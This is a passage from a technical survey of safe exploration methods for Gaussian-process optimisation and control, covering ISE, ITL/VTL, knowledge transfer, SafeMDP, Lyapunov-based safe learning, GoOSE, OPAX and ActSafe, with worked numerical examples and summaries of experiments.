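SafeOpt uses the Lipschitz constant to decide which certified inputs are expanders. Information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE) instead uses the Gaussian process to compute how much a reading inside the safe set would reveal about safety outside it (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*).

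For an outside input z, the model gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about this yes-or-no question is its entropy,

H(z) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when p is one half, and near zero when the model is almost sure either way. The information from a reading at x is the current entropy minus the entropy expected after the reading, averaged over the values it might take. ISE searches over all certified x and all z, and measures at the x of the most informative pair. To avoid a difficult integral, Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation:

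H(z) ≈ log 2 · exp(−μ(z)² / (π log 2 · σ(z)²))

Suppose the predicted margin at z is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that z is unsafe is 31%, and both formulas give an entropy of 0.62 nats. The engineers can measure at one of two certified inputs, both with a noise variance of 0.01.

| | Near the edge | Deep inside |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with s at z | 0.8 | 0.05 |
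| Information about the safety of z | 0.23 nats | 0.0007 nats |

Maximum-variance sampling would choose the input deep inside the safe set, while ISE would choose the one near the edge. ISE doesn't need to be given the edge's location or a limit on how steep s can be. If the noise variance near the edge were 1 instead of 0.01, a reading there would yield only 0.04 nats, and ISE might choose a less noisy input elsewhere. SafeOpt and StageOpt compare widths that don't include the noise of the next reading.

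When no input outside the safe set is left to learn about, the search for the best pair turns to the safety of inputs inside it. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the set stops growing, the variance everywhere in it tends to zero. The rate in the proof is extremely slow because a reading at an input that is almost certainly safe yields almost no information about its safety, even when its exact value is still uncertain. With predicted margins up to 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and γ fixed at 10, the bound is about 31,000 readings to bring every variance below 0.1, and more than 10²² to bring every variance below 0.01.

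ISE alone only enlarges the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* combines it with max-value entropy search to form ISE-BO. For each input certified as safe, ISE-BO computes how much information a measurement there would provide about safety and how much it would provide about the maximum of f, and keeps the larger amount. It then measures at the input where this amount is greatest. Early on, both amounts are often largest at the edge of the safe set. Once the edge is unlikely to contain the optimum, the information about the maximum vanishes there, but the information about safety remains and the set continues to grow. Both amounts are in nats, which avoids SafeOpt's problem with units, although according to the paper the comparison still works best when f and s have the same scale.

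When the number of inputs is finite, ISE-BO is proven to certify the reachable set and learn the value at its best input. The paper defines this set without L, as the inputs that every accurate Gaussian process would certify once its uncertainty inside the set is small enough. The proof's bound on the number of readings includes the number of truly safe inputs as a factor, so it is as loose as SafeOpt's.

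### Where the information criterion helped

ISE had a large advantage in the experiments only in some situations. Bottero and colleagues compared it with StageOpt's first stage on 100 random functions of two inputs, using a multiplier of 2. After each of 100 readings, they recorded how much of the region each method had certified. ISE did at least as well as StageOpt with every value of L they tried, and StageOpt's results depended strongly on L. But ISE did only about as well as an older rule that uses the Gaussian process to find expanders, by checking whether a reading equal to the upper bound would enlarge the safe set. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, with three controller settings, ISE and StageOpt needed similar numbers of readings.

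A one-dimensional test shows how a wrong L harms expansion even when the certificates don't depend on it. The constraint was s(x) = exp(−x) + 0.05, which is far above the threshold of 0 for negative x and approaches it for positive x, so the useful readings are at the positive end. When L was too small, StageOpt counted nearly every certified input as an expander and took unnecessary readings on the negative side. When L was too large, it sometimes found no expanders near the threshold.

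ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on the 50 random functions of two inputs described above, whether f and s were the same or independent. ISE-BO did better on an artificial function with a thin margin between the seed and the best region. It first learned the local peak on the near side, then moved to the narrow passage and kept measuring there until it could cross. SafeOpt did this only for suitable values of L, and the confined version of max-value entropy search stayed at the local peak.

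ISE-BO had a clearer advantage when the noise was unequal. The test function had two equally high peaks on opposite sides of the seed, with more noise on one side. In four and six dimensions, over 30 runs each, ISE-BO had lower regret than the methods based on SafeOpt. In the earlier paper, ISE did better in nine and ten dimensions, over 70 runs each. The methods that use only σ to choose points measured both sides about equally often, and their readings on the noisy side hardly enlarged the safe set. A symmetric function makes this mistake as harmful as possible, because the less noisy side leads to an equally good peak. All the methods searched along a random line at each step, because a full search over pairs of inputs would have been too slow in so many dimensions.

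### Uncertainty that no safe reading can remove

An outside input may remain uncertain however much the engineers learn about the safe set. Hübotter and colleagues separate this part of the uncertainty from the part that more readings can remove. They call the inputs that one may measure the sample space S, and the inputs that one wants to know about the target space A. The irreducible uncertainty at x is the variance that would remain if one knew the function exactly at every input in S:

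η²(x) = variance of f(x), given all the values of f in S

The variance that would remain at a point after unlimited readings inside S is zero for points in S and usually positive for points outside it. In the earlier engine example, one reading at 2,000 rpm left a variance of 0.636 at 2,500 rpm, and no number of further readings at 2,000 rpm could lower it below 0.632.

The kernel determines how much uncertainty outside the safe set would remain even after perfect measurement inside it. With the roughest common Matérn kernel, ν = 0.5, in one dimension, knowing the function exactly from 0 to 10 is no more useful for predicting it beyond 10 than knowing its value at 10 alone. Half a lengthscale past the edge, the standard deviation is still 0.80. If s(10) is 1 and the multiplier is 2, the engineers can certify inputs only up to 0.11 lengthscales past the edge until they measure beyond it. Functions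 modelled with a squared-exponential kernel are so smooth that knowing one exactly on any interval would in principle determine it everywhere. In practice, noise prevents this, because extrapolating far would require impossibly accurate readings.

Hübotter and colleagues analyse two rules for choosing the next reading in S. ITL, short for information-based transductive learning, minimises the remaining entropy of the target values. VTL, the variance-based version, minimises the sum of their variances. For both rules they prove that the variance at any target is at most

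η²(x) + C·γ_{A,S}(n)/√n

after n readings, for some constant C. The quantity γ_{A,S}(n) is the most that n readings in S can reveal about the targets. It is never greater than the information that the same readings could reveal about the function in S, and it can be much smaller if there are few targets. For targets inside S the bound improves to a constant times γ_{A,S}(n)/n.

The theorem requires diminishing returns for information about the targets, which can fail when a target is outside S. In one example, the kernel is squared-exponential, readings are noiseless and the target is one lengthscale beyond the edge of S. A reading one lengthscale inside the edge gives 0.009 nats about the target on its own, but 0.073 nats if there is already a reading at the edge, because the two readings together reveal a slope. Hübotter and colleagues discuss extensions to cases where diminishing returns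 hold only approximately.

ITL reduces to maximum-variance sampling when every permitted input is also a target and the noise is equal everywhere. A reading at x gives information about the rest of the function only through f(x), so when f(x) is a target, the information depends only on σ(x). Adding targets outside the safe set changes nothing as long as every input inside it remains a target. An entropy-based rule therefore starts to favour the edge of the safe set only when the experimenter stops targeting inside inputs whose exact values don't matter.

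When the targets were a small part of the sample space, ITL and VTL reduced uncertainty about them faster than maximum-variance sampling, which also measured inputs that gave no information about the targets. The advantage grew as that part shrank. Restricting maximum-variance sampling to permitted targets didn't solve the problem, because useful measurements can lie next to the targets instead of among them. If some targets are outside S, this restricted rule may never reduce their uncertainty to the irreducible level.

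### Targets that are both safe and good

For safe optimisation, Hübotter and colleagues use two safe sets to define the targets. The pessimistic set is the usual certified set, and the engineers may measure only there. The optimistic set contains every input that could still be safe, meaning that its upper bound for s reaches the threshold. The targets are the inputs in the optimistic set whose upper bound for f is at least as high as the highest lower bound for f in the pessimistic set. Targets may lie inside or outside the certified set, so one criterion covers both optimisation and expansion.

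In the example on the line, suppose the engineers know that f can't exceed 1.5 anywhere beyond 10 and have already found an input where f is 2. None of the outside inputs is then a target, so the method stops expanding. SafeOpt and StageOpt would keep measuring at 10 because it is an expander. The next section covers GoOSE, another algorithm that expands only towards inputs of interest, with the methods for moving systems.

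With high probability, all readings are safe and the regret relative to the reachable safe set eventually falls below any chosen level, provided the reducible uncertainty tends to zero. The proof needs no Lipschitz constant.

Hübotter and colleagues compared ITL and VTL with ISE and three versions of SafeOpt, one of which received the true Lipschitz constants. They used two artificial tasks, with one and two inputs and 10 runs each, and a task of tuning a quadcopter's controller, with 25 runs. ITL and VTL did at least as well as the other methods on every task, and neither violated a constraint. SafeOpt expanded the safe set too cautiously on the one-input and quadcopter tasks, and it also expanded the set in directions that could no longer contain the optimum. VTL did slightly better than ITL, which they attribute to the fact that the safety test depends on the variance at each input separately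 and VTL reduces exactly those variances.

The artificial tasks were built to expose weaknesses of the earlier methods, so they are weak evidence of how often such weaknesses matter. ISE was also at a disadvantage because it has no component for optimisation. ISE-BO would be the fairer competitor.

### Safe regions separated by unsafe ground

All these methods expand outwards from the seed. If unsafe inputs separate the seed from another safe region, the methods can never reach that region using a correct Lipschitz constant. In one dimension, suppose s first falls to the threshold at z. Because s changes by at most L per unit of distance, its margin above the threshold at any input x is at most L times the distance from x to z. A reading on the seed's side of z therefore certifies nothing beyond z, however accurate the reading. In several dimensions, each reading certifies a ball that contains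 no unsafe input. Every new ball is centred in the part already certified, so the certified region stays connected to the seed.

A Gaussian process has no such strict rule, but it also becomes less able to certify inputs as they get farther from the data. A single noiseless reading with a margin of three prior standard deviations certifies inputs up to 1.09 lengthscales away with a confidence multiplier of 2, and up to 0.41 lengthscales away with a multiplier of 7. Farther away, the prediction returns to the prior, which doesn't certify anything. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) explains theoretically why methods that use data from only one task can't discover separate safe regions. In practice, experts have to supply a safe seed in each region.

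Data from a related source task, such as a simulation or an earlier engine from the same production line, can replace the extra seeds. Li and colleagues model the constraint in both tasks with a joint Gaussian process. They assume that the two tasks are correlated and that plenty of source data already exist. If the source is a simulation, these data can come from dangerous inputs. The method calculates the part that depends only on the source data once, in advance, to keep the computation fast.

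Suppose the engineers know the source margin m exactly at some input, and the two margins have correlation ρ there, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both tasks. Without any nearby reading from the new engine, the model predicts a margin of ρm with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The smallest source margin that certifies the input is:

| Correlation | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 7 |
|---|---|---|
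| 0.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, an input far beyond the unsafe region can enter the safe set before anyone has measured near it. This happens at a correlation of 0.5 only when the source margin is extremely large. Li and colleagues report that transfer reduced the number of measurements needed in their experiments and found several separate regions.

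The engineers can check the correlation only where they have readings from the new engine, which at first means near the seed. If the real engine has a resonance that the simulation lacks, the two may agree closely at low speeds but differ at the points the method would jump to. Using a single correlation for the whole region would then make the engineers too confident in the simulation at those points.

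Another approach is to stop a test before it becomes dangerous. *GoSafe* (2021), the forerunner of the GoSafeOpt algorithm, extends SafeOpt to systems such as robots, whose state changes gradually during a test. The experimenter can try a controller setting outside the known safe set, monitor the state, and intervene if the robot approaches danger. The search can then reach safe regions separate from the known one, and the paper derives conditions under which it converges to the best safe setting overall.

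As Li and colleagues explain, the approach assumes that the system nears unsafe conditions slowly enough for an intervention to work. This is plausible for a robot that begins to lean, if its sensors are fast and a tested backup controller can bring it upright, but not for a drug dose or a sudden pressure spike, which may cause harm before anyone can react.

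## What changes when the points are states of a moving system?

On a test bench, engineers can take a reading at one engine speed and then switch to any other. A robot, however, must reach a given position and speed before it can learn how it behaves there, and it must also be able to leave. Each point in a moving system's safe set therefore needs a safe way in and a safe way back, as well as a safe value.

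The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects what it does next, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is what the controller does at one step, such as applying a torque. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

Zimmer and colleagues already account for part of this by starting each planned ramp where the last one ended. They check the probability that the whole ramp is safe, but not what the system can do afterwards.

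Travel also makes the order of the readings matter. In the first engine example, maximum-variance sampling took readings at 2,000, 3,500, 1,000 and 2,750. If these were positions in metres along a track, a rover would drive 5,750 metres to visit them in that order. If it went from 2,000 to 1,000 and then up to 3,500, taking the 2,750 reading on the way, it would drive 3,500 metres. The final standard deviations would be the same.

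### A way in and a way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, treat the case where the dynamics are known and only the safety of each state is unknown. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to a finite set of states linked by actions. A new state enters the set that the system may visit only if it passes three tests:

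- A reading at an already certified state, together with a Lipschitz constant, shows that its safety value is above the threshold.
- Some action leads to it from the previous set.
- From the new state, a sequence of actions through certified states leads back to the previous set.

The third test matters when a move is safe in only one direction. Suppose a rover moves in steps of one metre and can't climb slopes steeper than 30°. It can drive down a one-metre drop into a crater, since the limit applies only to climbing. But the way back is a 45° climb, so the rover can't leave unless the crater has a gentler exit.

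Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP then looks for expanders, and it drives to the most uncertain one by the shortest safe path. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the drives between readings can be long.

The experiment simulated a rover using real height data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. Without the third test, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Random exploration and a method that ignored the safety limit both eventually attempted an unsafe action.

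One of the other methods kept all three tests but dropped the expanders, so it always measured the most uncertain safe transition. This is maximum-variance sampling over the safe set, the comparison missing from the original SafeOpt experiments. The method stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations, because most of the uncertain transitions inside the safe set can't enlarge it. That cause is general, although the result comes from a single map.

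### Returning to rest

If the dynamics are unknown, the engineers can't check a return path by looking it up. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, instead use a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. This function, v, gives every state a number, like an energy, which is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. If every step under some policy lowers v for all states where v is at most some threshold c, the system never leaves this set of states and eventually comes to rest. Control engineers call the set a region of attraction.

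A Gaussian process models the dynamics, so the value of v after the next step is uncertain too. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance between states, its next value lies within L_v·β·σ of the prediction. The policy passes the test at a state if the upper end of this interval is below the current value of v.

Suppose v is 4.0 now, the model predicts 3.4 after the next step, L_v is 1 and β is 2. With σ = 0.2, the upper end is 3.8, so v must fall if the interval is correct. With σ = 0.4, the upper end is 4.2, and the state fails the test. The computer can check only a grid of states, so the method also requires a margin to cover the gaps between grid points.

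An exploratory action has to meet a weaker condition. It may raise v as long as the next state stays inside the region, because the policy can bring the system back from there. If the region contains all states with v up to 5, an action that raises v from 4.0 to a predicted 4.4 with σ = 0.2 is allowed, because the upper end of the interval for v is 4.8. The method measures the pair of state and action with the widest interval for v among all pairs that meet this condition. If L_v and β are constant, this is the pair with the greatest σ, so the rule is again maximum-variance sampling.

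These readings improve the model but don't change how the system behaves. A separate step uses the updated model to improve the policy. The theoretical version looks for the policy with the largest certified region. The practical version reduces the long-run cost of control, with a penalty for states where v might not fall. It then computes the certified region for the new policy, and if the region has shrunk, the engineers can go back to the old policy.

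The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the system never leaves the true region of attraction and the certified region eventually becomes as large as the one an ideal learner with the same Lyapunov function would find. As in SafeOpt's theorem, the number of readings needed includes the number of reachable grid points as a factor. The theorem also assumes that the system can get to any state in the region on request. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this requires a simulator that can start from any state, and so rules out ordinary learning on a running machine. The objection affects the exploration guarantee more than the safety guarantee, which holds wherever in the permitted set the system takes its readings.

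Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too gently and was stable only in a small region. After 50 readings, the certified region was larger and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy, a small neural network, controlled it much better than the initial one.

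The region grew because the model became more certain and the policy changed. Control improved because the policy step minimised its cost, which the rule for choosing readings isn't designed to do. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing the most uncertain pair contributed to either result, because it didn't compare that rule with any other. Fifty readings chosen another way might also have corrected a wrong mass. Berkenkamp and colleagues also restricted the rule to actions close to the current policy, because readings of very different actions rarely enlarge the region.

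Checking stability on a grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum has 10,000 states to check. A seven-joint robot arm has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, which gives 10²⁸ states.

### Exploring only towards a target

SafeMDP tries to certify every state it can reach as safe, which is wasteful if the rover only has to drive to one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes goal-oriented safe exploration (GoOSE), which explores only to determine whether a proposed target is safe. Hübotter and colleagues describe it as addressing the "undirected" expansion of SafeOpt.

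An ordinary algorithm that knows nothing about safety proposes the target. For optimisation this could be GP-UCB, and for a rover it could simply be the destination. GoOSE then works as follows:

1. If the target is in the certified set, measure it.
2. Otherwise, rank the states that might be safe but aren't yet certified, for example by the cost of the cheapest possible path through them to the target.
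3. Find the certified states where a high reading would immediately certify one of the best-ranked states.
4. Measure the most uncertain of these, update both sets and return to step 1.

If the target cannot be certified even under the most favourable values the data allow, GoOSE removes it and requests another. Step 4 is again maximum-variance sampling, but over a few states near the route. If every uncertified state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its readings essentially as SafeMDP does. GoOSE's worst-case guarantee has the same form as SafeMDP's and holds for any ranking, so only experiments can show what a good ranking saves.

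Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP and GoOSE on 800 artificial grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 cells. SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE to find a first safe path. They also simulated a rover on 64 routes across 16 places on Mars, and added SEO, an earlier method that aims to limit exploration, to the comparison. The table gives each method's average as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

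| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings, but its exploration route required about 18 times as much travel as SEO's. For a rover that can easily take readings while it drives, SEO may be the better choice, although it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues point out that GoOSE could also rank states by their distance from the rover. The Mars tests used 1,000 height readings from random locations on each map to set the kernel. Satellite images could supply such data for a new site on Mars, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to do without it.

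### One model for many tasks

GoOSE leaves large areas unexplored by design. If the rover later gets a different destination, it may have to explore again. A dynamics model that is accurate everywhere would work for any destination. This is the best argument for learning a function everywhere when the function describes how a system moves.

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, develop this idea without any safety constraint. Their algorithm, OPAX, can't request a reading at an arbitrary state. It chooses a policy, runs it for one episode of H steps, and learns from all the states along the way. The ideal policy would maximise the expected value of

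Σ log(1 + σ²(z_t)/λ²)

where z_t is the state and action at step t, λ² is the variance of the random disturbance in each step, and the sum runs over all steps and all components of the state. Apart from a factor of ½, each term is the information in one reading. The sum can overstate the total, because σ stays fixed during an episode, so two nearly identical states both count in full. The determinant that Zimmer and colleagues use for ramps discounts such repeats.

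To predict which states a policy will visit, OPAX needs the dynamics, which are unknown. It therefore plans optimistically. At every step, the planner may place the next state anywhere inside the model's confidence interval, and it chooses the policy and next states that together give the highest predicted information gain. If the true dynamics lie inside the intervals, this prediction is at least as high as the gain the best policy could achieve. When an episode yields less information than predicted, the cause is uncertainty about the states along the way, and the episode has reduced that uncertainty.

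With Gaussian disturbances, Sukhija and colleagues prove that after N episodes the greatest variance along a trajectory is, on average, at most of order

β_N · H^(3/2) · √(γ_N/N)

whichever policy the system then follows. On a fixed region where every input is available, the corresponding bound was γ_N/N. The square root and the extra factors are the price of planning with an imperfect model. Because β_N grows too, the bound tends to zero under the same condition as the error bound for a learned safe set, which for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 allows at most four inputs. A pendulum has three, the angle, the angular velocity and the torque, but a pole balanced on a cart has five. For disturbances with Gaussian-like tails that aren't exactly Gaussian, the bound contains β_N to the power of H. With β_N = 2 and 50 steps, this factor is about 10¹⁵.

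All the experiments were simulations, with 2 to 58 state variables. On a pendulum, methods that targeted uncertainty reduced the worst-case uncertainty faster than random actions. Planning optimistically made little difference. Simpler planners did just as well with Gaussian processes, and OPAX was only slightly ahead with neural network ensembles.

The more important test was how well the learned models worked on tasks that played no part in the exploration. Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with H-UCRL, a similar algorithm that explores with one task in mind. OPAX matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for and did much better on new ones, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards when H-UCRL had trained for running forwards. On a simulated robot arm with four blocks, OPAX was at least as good as the best alternative at picking up, throwing and flipping, but this result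 comes from only three runs.

### From model error to performance

A short calculation shows how accurate a model of the dynamics must be to serve for every task. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution for the next state is within ε of the true one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Suppose also that each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1.

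Start the model and the real system in the same state and follow the same policy in both. One can pair their random outcomes so that the two next states differ with probability at most ε. By the time of the reward after t steps, the two have separated with probability at most tε. The expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most tε. Adding up from t = 0 to H − 1 gives

error in the predicted total reward ≤ ε · H(H − 1)/2

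For H = 50 and ε = 0.001, the error is at most 1.2 out of a possible 50. If the engineers pick the policy with the highest predicted reward, that policy falls short of the best one by at most twice this error, or about 2.5. The bound holds for every reward between 0 and 1, including rewards for tasks nobody had thought of when collecting the data.

The error bound grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake affects everything after it. With the same ε and 500 steps, the bound is 125 out of a possible 500. At about 2,000 steps it reaches the largest possible total, so it is useless. Sukhija and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks also multiplies the number of steps by the sum of the uncertainties along the trajectory. Combined with their rate for the variance, this gives a bound that shrinks only like N^(−1/4), where N is the number of episodes, so halving it takes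 at least 16 times as many episodes.

An ε of 0.001 is also very hard to reach. Suppose the next state is a single number with a Gaussian disturbance of standard deviation λ, and the model knows λ but has a slightly wrong mean. Total variation is then about 0.4 times the error in the mean divided by λ, so the mean must be correct to within 0.0025λ. Getting the standard error that low by averaging readings at one state and action would take about 160,000 readings. A smooth kernel reduces the number needed there, since nearby readings count too. Total variation is the wrong measure for a system with no random disturbance, because any error in the predicted state makes it equal to 1.

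The bound fails if the policy leaves the region where ε was established. If a policy enters unexplored territory after 10 of 50 steps, the model may be wrong about all the remaining rewards, an error of up to 40. Planning makes this more likely, because a search for the highest predicted reward tends to select places where the model overestimates the reward. The engineers can limit this error by choosing only policies that, according to the model, leave the region with probability at most p. The model and the real system visit the same states until their paths diverge, so leaving the region adds at most pH to the error, which is 0.5 when p = 1% and H = 50 steps.

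When safety restricts exploration, the region is the set of states that the system can visit safely. A model of the dynamics in this set is useful for any task that a policy can perform without leaving the set, but it gives no guarantee for a task whose best policy goes outside the set.

### Exploring within a safety budget

Random disturbances also weaken the guarantee that the system can return. SafeMDP, GoOSE and the method by Berkenkamp and colleagues all assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If each step of a return path succeeds with probability 99.9%, a 50-step return succeeds with probability 95%, and the probability that 100 such returns in a row all succeed is below 1%.

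The algorithm ActSafe, by As and colleagues, therefore limits the expected cost of an episode. Engineers assign a cost to harmful events, say 1 for each collision, and set a budget d. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most d. This is a weaker guarantee than never entering an unsafe state. With d = 0.1, a policy that collides once every ten episodes on average counts as safe.

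ActSafe adds such a constraint to OPAX-style exploration. It permits a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the budget under every model of the dynamics that is consistent with the data. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs the permitted policy whose trajectory is most uncertain. It then searches for a policy with high reward under the same constraint.

ActSafe doesn't search for expanders. It argues that reducing uncertainty throughout the safe set will enlarge the set, since less uncertainty lowers the worst-case cost of policies just outside it. This works because the method treats the cost and the reward as known functions of the state and action. The dynamics are the only unknown, so every measurement of them helps to judge both safety and performance.

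Their theorem states that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget and the final policy is nearly the best in the reachable safe set. It requires enough episodes n for n/(γ_n β_n⁴) to exceed a threshold proportional to the sixth power of the number of steps. For 50 steps, the sixth power is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. If β_n grows like √γ_n, the theorem also needs a very smooth kernel. With a Matérn kernel, the ratio grows without limit only if there are fewer than ν inputs, so with ν = 2.5 it may never reach the threshold, even for a pendulum. With a squared-exponential kernel, the ratio eventually exceeds any threshold.

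In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, with Gaussian process models and ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety penalty. OPAX and a version of ActSafe that relied on the model's mean prediction both did. But ActSafe earned a lower final reward than the other two for swinging the pendulum upright, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

ActSafe also applies the idea to simulated robots that steer by camera images, with ensembles of neural networks as the model. The theorem doesn't cover this version unless the ensemble's uncertainty is reliable, and a network with random initial weights contains no information about safety. Every method therefore began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, in which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the alternatives and earned a slightly lower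 reward than the best of them. In tasks where the robot earned a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that optimised for reward from the start. The warm-up takes the place of the safe seed, and on a real robot someone would have to supervise it or replace it with a simulation.

### Simulation and hardware

None of the experiments in this section used a physical machine, although the Mars tests used real terrain. When safe methods have run on real systems, they have mostly tuned the few settings of a simple controller, as in the 2026 pendulum test described earlier. In such tests, each input is a controller setting and each reading is a whole trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that these methods need someone to reset the system between trials, so they rely on the experimenter to return it to its starting state.

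A factory process that runs all day can't be reset this way. The controller in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* explores during normal operation instead. It visits fewer uncertain states than a dedicated experiment would, but each reading requires only a small departure from normal production.
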